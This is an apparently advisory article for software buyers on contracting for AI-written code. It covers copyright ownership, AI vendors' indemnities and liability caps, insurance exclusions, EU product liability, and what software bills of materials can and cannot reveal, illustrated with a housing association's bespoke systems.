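In the main American case, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their open-source code almost word for word without their names or the licence terms. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one of their claims, which relied on a law against removing copyright information from a work. Judge Miller reasoned in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot had removed nothing, because it creates new works that never contained the information. The court refused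 to consider a separate argument about what happened to the code during training because the programmers had raised it too late.

The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the trial judge earlier declined to dismiss the claim that the companies had broken open-source licences. No court has decided that claim yet.

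The appeal offers buyers little reassurance. The three claims left in the case did not include ordinary copyright infringement, so the court did not decide whether Copilot's close copies of code infringe the original author's rights. The defendants are also the companies that make the tool. An author who found their code in the housing association's system could sue the association or its supplier, and the ruling would not settle that case.

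### Does the buyer own the code?

Contracts for custom software usually transfer all intellectual property rights in the deliverables to the buyer. HWL Ebsworth points out that such a clause assumes those rights exist. If the law gives no copyright in a piece of AI-written code, the buyer gets no copyright in that code.

If the code had no copyright, the buyer could still use it, and the supplier couldn't use copyright to prevent that. But the buyer couldn't use copyright to stop anyone else from copying the code. This would matter a lot to a games studio or a company that plans to sell the system to others, but hardly at all to a housing association, which doesn't compete on its repairs software.

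American law gives copyright only to human authors. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the US Copyright Office's January 2025 report on AI outputs, which concluded that a person can get copyright by arranging AI material creatively enough or by changing it enough. Prompts alone, with the tools then available, did not give users enough control to make them authors. A developer who designs a module and rewrites much of what the assistant suggests therefore has a fairly good claim, much stronger than that of a developer who gives an agent a task and approves the result.

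A federal appeals court has since backed the basic rule, holding in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. But Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the only author of a picture, so the court didn't need to decide how much a person must contribute, which is the main question for code that a developer and an agent wrote together.

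Buyers who want to register copyright in the United States also need their supplier to tell them which parts of the software AI wrote. The UK government notes that applicants there must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and describe what the human author contributed. The milestone statement from the disclosure clause would help with this too.

British law is more generous, at least for now. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. This can include code, because the law treats computer programs as literary works. The legal author is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work, and the UK government says this will usually be the person who typed the prompt. If a freelancer writes the tenants' app with an agent, the author may well be the freelancer,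 and the association would then need the freelancer's rights as well as the firm's.

The section may also contradict itself. It applies only to original works, and courts now define originality by the author's own creative choices, which a work with no human author can't have. The UK government thinks a court is unlikely to decide that the section never applies, but no case law shows how it would work.

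In the same report the government proposed to remove this protection and keep copyright for works that people create with AI's help. The law firm RPC considers removal likely (*UK Government's report on copyright and AI*). The government hadn't removed it by October, when the chair of a parliamentary committee complained that it still hadn't said what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). A buyer who expects to use a system for ten years shouldn't rely on section 9(3).

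The law firm HWL Ebsworth suggests a warranty that the buyer can own, assign and enforce the rights in the deliverables. A supplier that uses AI agents heavily can't know this is true, especially if the buyer wants to enforce its rights in America. The supplier can promise that it has transferred every right it has, obtained the rights of its staff and freelancers, and identified the parts AI mainly wrote. If one component gives the buyer its commercial advantage, the contract can require a person to write that component.

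A buyer can also rely on secrecy instead of copyright. HWL Ebsworth recommends treating AI outputs as confidential and forbidding the supplier to reuse them for other customers. However, a contract binds only the people who sign it, and some deliverables can't be kept secret. The association can run the repairs system on its own server and keep the source code private, but the mobile app goes onto thousands of phones, where a determined competitor can take it apart.

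### No AI at all

A promise that nobody used AI is often false for reasons the supplier can't see. Liu and colleagues found AI-written changes in 6,699 fairly popular open-source projects, counting only changes that left a record. A firm could write all its own code by hand and still deliver AI-written code by installing the current version of chardet, a library that an AI agent rewrote.

A warranty against AI-written code should explicitly cover only code that people write for the project. The supplier can then make the promise truthfully if it controls its developers' tools and has asked its freelancers whether they use AI. Acceptance tests would not reliably reveal a breach, and methods for detecting AI code are too uncertain to settle a dispute on their own.

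### Testing the software and ignoring who wrote it

A buyer can avoid some of these difficulties by not asking who wrote the code. Under this approach, the supplier should promise that the software meets its specification, resists attack and runs fast enough, and the buyer should test for all three. Similar wording from HWL Ebsworth requires deliverables to be free from material inaccuracies "regardless of how they are produced". With promises like these, neither side has to define an AI tool, the supplier has no reason to hide using one, and the buyer can prove a breach from the software itself.

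The evidence on defects somewhat supports this view. If Mao and colleagues are right that AI and human code trigger high-risk warnings at about the same rate, a rule against AI would be a poor way to get secure software. Buyers of off-the-shelf software can usually only test the product, since they can't inspect it during development.

But the approach relies on good tests, and AI may make different mistakes from people. Improta and colleagues note that today's review habits and testing tools developed around human errors. A developer reviewing AI code has to look for unfamiliar errors, such as calls to a library that doesn't exist. The supplier's agent may have written both the code and the supplier's tests, so the buyer should write some of the acceptance tests itself, particularly for cases the specification mentions only briefly.

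Even excellent tests will also miss some problems. The repairs system will assign plumbers just as well if nobody owns its copyright. A buyer that cares about ownership may not discover this until a competitor copies the code, or until someone who wants to buy the business asks which parts a person wrote. Licence problems can stay hidden in the same way.

Testing the software also can't reveal that a developer pasted tenants' records into a chatbot. HWL Ebsworth would have the supplier confirm whether AI tools logged or kept the customer's data, and certify that it has deleted the data from them. The supplier can check this for its own accounts, but it has to rely on the AI company for the rest. It is safer to give the developers fake tenant records. They can build and test almost all of the system with these, which leaves much less real data for anyone to leak.

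The hardest thing to test is whether anyone understands the code. The one-day change exercise helps, but it covers only one part of the system. As part of acceptance, the association can also require a walkthrough in which a named developer explains each main part to the association's technical adviser and answers questions without an AI assistant. The association should hold this meeting before the final payment, while the firm still has a reason to attend.

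## Who pays when AI-written code fails or infringes?

When a warranty turns out to be false, the buyer can claim damages, but how much it collects depends on the liability cap and on what the supplier can afford. The supplier may hope to recover the money from the company behind its AI tool. AI companies help business customers with copyright claims under certain conditions, but accept almost no responsibility for code that fails.

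Suppose the housing association pays its six-person software firm £300,000 for the rent accounting system, and the contract caps the firm's liability at 100% of the fees. The firm's agent writes the login code, and the freelancer uses an AI assistant to write the tenants' mobile app. After delivery, an attacker gets in through a flaw in the login code, and the association spends £2 million investigating the attack, rebuilding its records and compensating tenants. Another company then alleges that the mobile app contains its code, and the association spends £400,000 on legal costs and a settlement.

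### What the AI company will pay for

The AI company will pay almost none of the £2 million. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the model's output "as is" and must decide whether a person should review it. Outside its indemnities, Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and excludes lost data and lost profits. If the firm's subscriptions cost £6,000 a year, it could recover at most £6,000, and only after showing that Anthropic had breached a term. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, the business contract for the Cursor code editor, has a similar cap. These limits seem fair, since the AI company doesn't know whether its customer is writing a rent system or a game.

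Some AI companies lift their usual liability caps for infringement claims. Anthropic promises to defend business customers against claims that its output infringes someone's intellectual property, and to pay what a court awards, with no cap. Anysphere makes a similar uncapped promise. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI also leaves its indemnity for output uncapped, and agrees not to weaken it materially without the customer's written agreement.

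Whether the firm gets this protection depends on its account. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, give the indemnity to API customers, who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, and to "Enterprise" customers. "Enterprise" includes the education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT but not ChatGPT Business, which a six-person firm might well use. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to people who use Cursor without a business agreement, include an indemnity clause that protects only Anysphere. They also cap its liability at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. If the freelancer wrote the mobile app on a $20-a-month plan, the most anyone could recover from Anysphere is $120.

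New features may also lack protection. OpenAI excludes its beta services from every indemnity. By contrast, GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) announced an uncapped indemnity for preview features from 9 July 2025, though individual users don't get it.

### How a supplier can lose the protection

OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the output "was modified, transformed, or used in combination" with products or services from elsewhere. On a literal reading, a developer who renamed one variable would lose the indemnity, and so would almost anyone who put the code into a larger program. OpenAI might be more generous in a dispute, but its customer would be relying on goodwill.

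Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes or combinations, so a firm should still be protected if the agent copied a function and a developer edited a different part of the file. Anysphere has a similar rule. The difference from OpenAI's wording matters because a supplier that has promised human review will employ people who change the code. Under OpenAI's wording, that supplier would have a weaker claim to protection than a firm that pasted in everything without reading it.

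Microsoft, which owns GitHub, defends business customers against infringement claims over their "use or distribution" of output. Customers must have left the safety filters on and had the right to use whatever they put into the prompt. They lose protection if they should have known that their use was likely to infringe. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* adds a condition for GitHub tools such as Copilot. The customer must either set a filter to block suggestions that match public code or obey the licences that the tool cites. A customer seeking protection has to prove that it did so, so it needs a record of its settings from when the code was written.

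The filter may not cover code written by agents. According to a post on Microsoft's community site, it did not apply to Copilot's coding agent at the time, so a firm could meet the condition by turning the filter on even though its agent's code went unfiltered. The post also describes the indemnity as covering an "unmodified suggestion", although Microsoft's product terms don't exclude all edited output. A buyer should therefore ask its supplier for the contract terms and check that they are the ones that apply to that supplier. GitHub's *Customer Terms* list one document for firms that licensed Copilot directly before 5 March 2026 and another for later purchases, while firms that buy through Microsoft come under their Microsoft agreement.

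### Does the protection reach the supplier's customer?

The housing association has no contract with the AI company, so it can't claim from that company directly. Anysphere gives no rights to outsiders except its own affiliates. Anthropic protects the customer's "personnel, successors, and assigns", and the association could argue that it became an "assign" when the firm transferred the copyright in the code. The argument is weak because the same terms forbid customers to transfer their contractual rights without Anthropic's consent.

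The association therefore needs an indemnity from the firm, which then has to claim from the AI company. That works best if the copyright owner sues the firm, because OpenAI and Microsoft both cover distributing the output as well as using it. If the owner sues only the association, the firm's loss is a debt to its own client, and whether the AI company covers it depends on the wording of the company's promise. Anysphere covers losses "arising out of" a third party's infringement claim, which seems broad enough. Anthropic could reply that the association is only asking for money under a contract, though Anthropic's definition doesn't clearly exclude such a claim.

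All three companies also insist on controlling the defence. The firm can't hand over control of a case in which the association is the defendant, so their contract should require the association to let the AI company's lawyers take over if that company accepts the claim. The contract should also require the firm to report a claim immediately, since it can lose the protection if it gives notice late.

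Anysphere also limits customers to one year to start a federal claim and two years to start a state one, from the events behind the dispute. An English buyer normally has six years to sue its supplier for breach of contract. If the association sues in year four, the firm may have to pay when it's too late to recover anything from Anysphere.

Customers of all three companies must also cover claims against the AI company over material they put into the tool. If the association gave the firm the source code of its old rent system, and a developer fed it to an agent without the code owner's permission, the owner might sue the AI company. The firm would then have to pay for the AI company's defence. A buyer should therefore tell its supplier who owns any code it hands over.

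### The same losses under three contracts

In this example, the firm is responsible for both the security flaw and the copyright claim. It can pay £150,000 itself before it becomes insolvent, and its insurance pays up to £1 million a year in total. The AI company pays nothing. A standard cap limits the firm's total liability to £300,000. A contract with higher caps for named AI risks might set separate limits of £1 million each for security failures in AI-written code and for infringement. An uncapped indemnity would make the firm liable for both losses in full.

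| Contract | What the firm owes | Association's remaining loss if the insurer pays | Association's remaining loss if the policy excludes AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cap | £300,000 | £2.1 million | £2.25 million |
| Higher caps | £1.4 million | £1.25 million | £2.25 million |
| Uncapped indemnity | £2.4 million | £1.25 million | £2.25 million |

If the insurer pays, the association collects £850,000 more under the higher caps than under the standard cap. Removing the caps altogether adds £1 million to what the firm owes, but the association collects no more because the firm has run out of money. If the insurer refuses to pay, the association collects £150,000 under any of the three contracts.

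The order of events also matters under the standard cap. If the security flaw comes first, it uses up the whole £300,000, and the firm owes nothing for the copyright claim. The firm then has no loss to pass on, so an AI vendor that would have paid the £400,000 may not have to. The contract should put infringement under a separate cap, or at least entitle the buyer to whatever the firm can recover from its AI vendor.

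One weakness of the higher cap for security is that it applies only to AI-written code. If the association can't prove that the agent wrote the login code, the general cap applies, and the firm owes £700,000 instead of £1.4 million. It is better to define the higher cap by the kind of loss, such as a breach of personal data, so that nobody has to prove whether AI wrote the faulty code.

A buyer should check which losses the contract excludes before it negotiates the cap. Suppliers often exclude lost data. If the association's contract did so, and £700,000 of the £2 million went on rebuilding records, the association couldn't claim that part however high the cap. Caps also don't bind the tenants, who can claim compensation under UK data protection law from the association, or from the firm if it handled their data and broke its own duties.

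### When a court will ignore a cap

An English supplier can't limit its liability for fraud, or for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, its limits on liability for other losses from negligence, and for breach in its written standard terms, must be reasonable. The supplier has to prove that the limits were reasonable given what both sides knew, or should have known, when they signed. If the limit is a sum of money, the judge considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

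In the poll tax case, *St Albans v ICL*, the supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 despite having £50 million of insurance, and the courts refused to enforce the cap. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limit at the contract price, about £105,000, against a claim for £5.5 million. The judges thought that two experienced businesses of similar strength could decide who should bear the risk. A housing association that negotiated its contract with a six-person firm would probably be held to the cap too. It would have a better chance of defeating a cap imposed by a large supplier that refused to discuss its standard terms. The Act also doesn't govern terms about creating or transferring copyright, so the test may not apply to a limit on an infringement promise.

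The firm would struggle to use the Act against its AI company. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with British customers, and Anysphere's contracts are generally under Texas law. American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, though many states make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate harm.

### Product liability in the European Union

European Union countries must put new product liability rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect in the product caused the damage.

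If an Irish landlord commissions an app that controls tenants' hot water and a bug scalds a tenant, the tenant can claim from the firm that wrote the app, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the faulty line. The landlord may also be liable, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product designed or manufactured for them. Neither the firm nor the landlord can use a liability cap to limit the tenant's claim.

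Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It doesn't cover pure economic loss, property used only for work, or data used for work even part of the time. The landlord therefore can't use it to recover lost rent or the cost of a new app. Data leaks fall under data protection law instead. If the £2 million attack had happened in Ireland, a tenant whose family photos the app destroyed might have a claim under the directive, but the landlord would still depend on its contract. The directive doesn't bind the United Kingdom, but British firms that sell software in the EU can face claims under it.

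If the landlord compensates the tenant, it can try to recover the money from the firm under national law. But a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree by contract not to seek repayment from that firm. A boiler maker that buys a control module from a six-person supplier should check the supplier's terms for such a waiver, which would leave the boiler maker to bear the full cost of compensating an injured customer.

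The firm probably can't recover from the AI company that supplies its coding assistant in the same way. The assistant isn't part of the finished app, and the directive's preamble treats "mere source code" as information instead of a product, so it would be hard to call the AI company a component manufacturer. The firm is also responsible for defects in any free open-source code it builds into a product it sells, and it can't pass that liability to the volunteers who wrote the code.

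### Insurance that excludes AI

A software firm usually relies on professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims that its work was faulty. Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so exclusions in professional policies matter more to a software buyer. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for professional liability and other policies that applies to almost any use of AI. A policy with that exclusion would be unlikely to cover a firm for faults in login code that its AI agent wrote.

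A policy that doesn't mention AI will often cover an AI agent's mistakes as it would any other careless work, but the insurer may still dispute a claim if the firm misdescribed how it writes code. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must give its insurer a fair account of the risk. Suppose a firm carelessly says that its staff write all the code and pays a £3,000 premium, when the insurer would have charged £4,000 if it had known about the AI. The insurer can then pay only three-quarters of a claim, or £750,000 of £1 million. If it would have refused to insure the firm, it may owe nothing. A supplier that hides its AI use from its insurer can therefore harm a buyer, even if the buyer knew about the AI.

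Open-ended indemnities can also leave a supplier uninsured. Professional insurance policies commonly exclude liability that a firm accepted by contract and wouldn't otherwise have had. If a supplier was careful and its AI agent still reproduced someone's code, the supplier might owe the buyer money under the indemnity and be unable to claim it from its insurer.

An insurance certificate usually shows the policy's limit and dates, but not its exclusions. The association should ask the firm's broker to confirm in writing that the policy covers software development and has no AI exclusion, and to state whether the £1 million limit applies to each claim or to the whole year. The firm also needs to keep the insurance after delivery, because these policies normally pay only for claims made while they are in force. If the firm becomes insolvent, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010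 lets the association claim directly from the insurer, but the insurer can generally still rely on the policy's exclusions.

### Should the supplier accept unlimited liability?

The supplier's best argument is that the price is too low to cover the risk. If it makes a 15% profit on the rent system, it earns £45,000, so the £2 million attack would cost more than the profit on 44 such projects. The supplier also doesn't control how many tenants' records the association keeps, for how long, or whether it has backups. The association can limit those losses and buy its own cyber insurance. On copyright, the supplier can't inspect the model's training data and may get no help from its AI vendor.

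Unlimited liability can also attract the wrong bidders. A careful firm with assets to lose may refuse the contract or charge more for it, while a firm with no assets risks little by signing.

The buyer can reply that the supplier chose the tool, the account and the settings, and kept at least part of the saving from using AI. Only the supplier can make its developers read the agent's code before delivery. If its liability is capped at £300,000, the supplier owes the same whether a flaw costs £300,000 or £3 million, so it has less reason to spend longer reviewing the login code. The fee is also a poor guide to the possible harm, because a flaw in a £20,000 login module can expose as many tenants as a failure of the whole system.

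The supplier is right to object to unlimited liability, at least if it is small, but a cap equal to its fee is often too low. A sensible cap for data breaches and infringement would match the insurance the supplier can show it has. If the supplier could raise its insurance limit to £2 million for an extra £5,000 a year, the association could offer to pay that amount and raise the caps to match. This would reduce the loss left to the association in the earlier example from £1.25 million to £250,000.

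Unlimited liability is easier to justify for conduct the supplier controls, such as knowingly hiding a breach. But a small supplier still couldn't pay a large claim, and its insurer won't cover deliberate wrongdoing. If the supplier belongs to a larger group, a guarantee from the parent company may be worth more to the buyer than removing the liability cap.

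## Does a software bill of materials show whether AI wrote the code?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) does not show whether AI wrote the code. It is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. A buyer can learn from it which open-source packages the supplier used, and their versions and licences, but not how the supplier wrote its own code. A firm that gave all its programming to an AI agent and a firm that banned AI could supply SBOMs with the same entries. Buyers should still ask for an SBOM, because AI agents choose and install packages, and those packages should appear in it.

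### What a buyer does with the list

If researchers find a serious flaw in a library that thousands of web applications use, the housing association can search the repairs system's SBOM for the library's name and version. Without an SBOM, it has to ask the six-person firm and wait for an answer. Organisations with hundreds of systems automate the search by comparing every SBOM with public databases of known flaws. An SBOM also lists licences, so a lawyer can look for copyleft packages. For off-the-shelf software, it may be the only information a customer gets about what the software contains.

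Most SBOMs follow one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes part of an SBOM for a face recognition project. The excerpt starts with the format, the date and the tool that produced the list. It then lists components, such as version 2.5.3 of the package facenet-pytorch, under the permissive MIT licence.

### Seventeen fields and no author

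On 29 July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain, together with the National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces a 2021 list from the US Commerce Department and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. It creates no legal duty. Eight of the fields describe a component, and the supplier fills them in for every package in the software. The other nine describe the SBOM itself.

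Here are all 17 for the repairs system, with invented values.

| Field | In the 2021 list? | Entry for the repairs system |
|---|---|---|
| Component name | Yes | Tenant Repairs |
| Component version | Yes | 1.0.0 |
| Component producer | Yes, as "supplier name" | The six-person firm |
| Component identifiers | Yes | pkg:generic/tenant-repairs@1.0.0 |
| Component dependency relationship | Yes | Includes the web framework Django and 61 other packages |
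| Component licence | No | Proprietary |
| Component hash value | No | 7d1f…c09a |
| Component hash algorithm | No | SHA-256 |
| SBOM author | Yes | The six-person firm |
| SBOM timestamp | Yes | 20 November 2026, 16:05 |
| SBOM author signature | No | The firm's digital signature |
| SBOM version | No | 1.0 |
| SBOM data format name | No | CycloneDX |
| SBOM data format version | No | 1.6 |
| SBOM tool name | No | cdxgen |
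| SBOM tool version | No | 12.0.0 |
| SBOM generation context | No | After build |

If an AI agent wrote the whole system instead of the firm's programmers, only the hash in the software bill of materials would have to change. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the finished file, and changing one character of the program changes it. But two human programmers would also produce different hashes, and nobody can tell from a hash who or what wrote the code.

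Some of the field names could mislead a buyer who is looking for signs of AI. The "SBOM author" is the organisation that made the inventory. The "SBOM tool name" is the program that compiled the inventory, not the developers' code editor. "Generation context" is the stage at which the supplier made the SBOM, such as before or after turning the source code into a working program. The producer of the repairs system is the firm, whether its staff or an AI agent wrote the code.

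After an AI agent rewrote the chardet library, a buyer who compared an old SBOM with a new one would see a later version number and an MIT licence in place of a copyleft one. The new licence is a good reason to ask questions, but the entry would look the same if the maintainer had rewritten the library by hand.

CISA also wants a supplier that leaves a required field empty to state whether it doesn't know the answer or is withholding it. A buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential data. This doesn't help reveal undisclosed AI because there is no field for AI use, so a supplier can sign an SBOM that doesn't mention its coding agent without withholding anything CISA asks for.

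The formats allow more than the minimum. CycloneDX 1.5 introduced an optional "formulation" section that describes how software was created, trained or deployed, and a willing supplier could name its coding agent there. CycloneDX 2.0, which its maintainers planned to release in autumn 2026, adds a place to state what a coding agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve its actions. The announcement of version 2.0 mentions no field for who wrote a given piece of code. Change histories and build records come closer to showing this.

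### An AI SBOM covers the AI inside a product

A buyer who wants to know whether AI wrote a supplier's code might ask for an "AI SBOM" and get the wrong document, because an AI SBOM lists the models, datasets and related parts inside an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on its contents in May, and CISA was among the agencies behind it. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the guidance groups this information into seven clusters. One describes the document itself, and the others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

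The repairs system contains no AI, so the firm could truthfully reply that an AI SBOM doesn't apply, even if an agent wrote every line. If the association later ordered a chatbot for tenants, the firm would list the chatbot's model, with its version, producer and licence, but not the agent that wrote the code around it.

The association should ask for an AI SBOM if it buys the chatbot. The G7 guidance has an entry for how the system uses data, which can include whether the data helps to improve a model. That entry would cover tenants' conversations with the chatbot, but not records that a developer pasted into a coding assistant while building it.

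If an ordinary SBOM lists a library that connects software to an AI company's models, the finished product can probably call a model. The buyer should ask about that, but it isn't evidence that AI wrote the code.

### Packages that only a model would suggest

AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the packages they named against the public registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model named them. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

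An invented package name usually does no harm. The developer or agent tries to install the package, gets an error and picks another, so the name never reaches the SBOM. But if an attacker has already registered the name and published malicious code under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting, the installation succeeds and the package goes into the product.

This seems to be rare. Someone registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and the rate was no higher for names that Churilov's own list had accidentally made public. But at least 23 names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and somebody registered another with malware after the tests. The main concern is agents that install packages without a person involved, because an odd name may go unnoticed.

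A buyer can check for this by looking up each package in the SBOM on its online registry, which shows when the package first appeared and who publishes it. If the repairs system relies on a package created three weeks before delivery, the association should ask the firm who chose it and why. A strange package doesn't prove that AI was involved, because attackers have long registered misspelled versions of popular names to catch developers who mistype them.

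An SBOM might name a coding agent, because some agents come as packages that a developer could add to the project's list of development tools. However, some SBOM tools leave out development packages. Most developers instead install their assistants in an editor or on their own computer, where an SBOM tool that scans the project won't find them.

### Code that never reaches the list

An SBOM is much worse at showing copied fragments. CISA treats code that a developer pastes in from another project as effectively a dependency, and suggests that the supplier list it as if it were a separate local copy of that project. But this is only a suggestion in a footnote, and the supplier can follow it only if it knows the code was copied, which a developer who accepts code suggested by an AI usually doesn't know.

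Some tools look for copied code, but only crudely. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, cdxgen, guesses from filenames, so it counts a file with "jquery-3.2.1" in its name as version 3.2.1 of the jQuery library. Cdxgen gives these guesses its lowest confidence score, and it sometimes misreads a comment as a package. This method can't find a function copied into one of the firm's own files, because the filename doesn't show where the function came from.

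That undermines one of the main uses of an SBOM. CISA says a buyer should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect it if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. If an agent reproduced the flawed function from that component, the association would check the list, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was unaffected. Likewise, the licence field can't show a copyleft fragment in the firm's own code.

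Agents could widen this gap by using fewer packages. In CyberScoop's *The slow rise of SBOMs meets the rapid advance of AI*, Sounil Yu of the security company Knostic said he had instructed a coding assistant to build software with no dependencies, using open source only as a template. An SBOM for that software would list almost nothing. Brian Fox of Sonatype, which sells software supply chain tools, called the idea of a future without reused components "kind of insane". Allan Friedman, who led the work on the 2021 list, doubted that models trained on package-heavy JavaScript would stop using packages.

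Both sides were arguing about the whole industry, and Fox and Friedman are probably right about most of it. But a single supplier can already do what Yu did. A buyer who receives a surprisingly short SBOM for a large system should ask what code the supplier wrote in place of the usual packages, and who will fix that code. It has only one customer to report its flaws, while a package may have thousands of users who do so.

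### Different tools, different lists

CISA excludes accuracy, coverage and completeness from the scope of its minimum elements for an SBOM. A digital signature lets the buyer check who signed the list and that nobody changed it afterwards, but a supplier can sign a list with half the packages missing. An appendix to the guidance states that improvements since 2021 mean "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", but the research doesn't support this.

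A 2023 study ran six SBOM tools on 26 open-source Java projects and found that they could list different packages for the same project, according to TechInformed. Newer and much larger studies have found the same problem. Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 projects written mainly in C, C++, Java and Python. They compared the tools in pairs, dividing the number of packages both found by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists 100 packages, another lists 40 and they agree on 10, the score is 10%. Average scores ranged from 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. When the team repeated the tests a year later with newer versions of the tools, the main problems remained.

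The tools also handled licences poorly, with an accuracy below 20%. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy against 100 Python projects they had checked by hand. Part of the problem was in the projects, since about 74% of the 660 packages in that sample had no explicit version.

Prado and colleagues tested three tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. For each project, they created a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need. They then counted how many of those packages each tool listed.

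| Tool | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed | JavaScript entries with a licence | JavaScript entries with a hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | 75.8% | 98.2% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | 0% | 0% |

The low JavaScript figures look worse than they are because Syft and Trivy leave out many packages that developers use only for building and testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 used only in development. Leaving those out is reasonable if the buyer cares only about what runs on its server, but less so if it worries about what an agent installed on the supplier's computers, where a malicious testing package could steal passwords.

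The missing fields are a more serious problem. None of the three tools filled in the supplier's name for any package, although the 2021 list already included that field. A firm that sends a customer the unedited output of one of these tools will fall short of the 2026 minimum. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which an honest firm could send without noticing.

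An SBOM can also omit packages that someone installs by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites research by Kawaguchi and colleagues on more than 3,500 container images, which are bundles of software ready to run. About half included at least one manually installed package, and well-known SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. A coding agent with access to a server can install software in the same way.

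If a buyer's own scan doesn't match the supplier's SBOM, the buyer shouldn't assume that the supplier lied, because the tools may have counted different things.

### What buyers can demand

American federal agencies may require an SBOM but don't have to. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a 23 January memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, withdrew two earlier memos on software security and described the processes under the main one as "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides how to check its suppliers, and may add a contract term that requires a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, the term should cover the software actually running for customers. The old rules did not strictly require SBOMs either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based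 Approach* (2026). OMB's memorandum refers agencies to CISA's 2025 draft, so a new contract should name the July 2026 version instead.

The United States is stricter about medical devices. According to Morgan Lewis, since March 2023 manufacturers have had to include an SBOM when they seek approval for devices covered by the cybersecurity rules, and the regulator may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient.

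The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs compulsory for a much wider range of products. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of products with digital elements must include one in their technical documentation. But CyberScoop reports that the SBOM is for the authorities that supervise the market, and need cover only top-level components. If the Irish landlord from the earlier example commissions a new hot water app in 2028, the regulator will be able to ask for the SBOM, but the landlord will still need a contract term to get a copy. A top-level list would show the packages that an AI agent chose directly, but not their dependencies.

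Buyers of off-the-shelf software may struggle to get an SBOM. Most software providers still don't supply them, according to CyberScoop, partly because their lawyers don't want to disclose more than they must. A buyer of bespoke software can ask for one before it signs. The housing association's contract could require the firm to deliver, with every milestone, the lockfile and an SBOM that meets CISA's 2026 minimum and covers development packages as well as runtime ones. The association's technical adviser could then generate a second list with another tool and ask the firm about any package that appears in only one of them. If nobody at the firm can explain what a package does, the firm should remove it before the association pays.

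## What records can show how the code was written?

A buyer that wants to know whether AI wrote its software needs records made while the code was being written. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of tools for detecting agents' work, advises the makers of coding agents to label each change as the agent saves it, because later detection can't recover a label that someone has removed.

Suppose a developer at the six-person firm asks an AI agent to add the screen where tenants cancel a repair. By the time the association receives the screen, the firm may have records ranging from the agent's log to a signed statement about the finished program. The early records contain the most about the use of AI but are the easiest to lose, and the better-protected later ones contain almost nothing about it.

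### The tool's own log

The program that runs a coding agent can save a transcript of the prompts, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and its replies. This transcript is probably the only record that would show that a developer pasted in tenants' details, or that the agent looked up a copyleft project. The firm has far less information about how its developers used autocomplete. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* that only the tool vendors have detailed data on which suggestions developers accepted.

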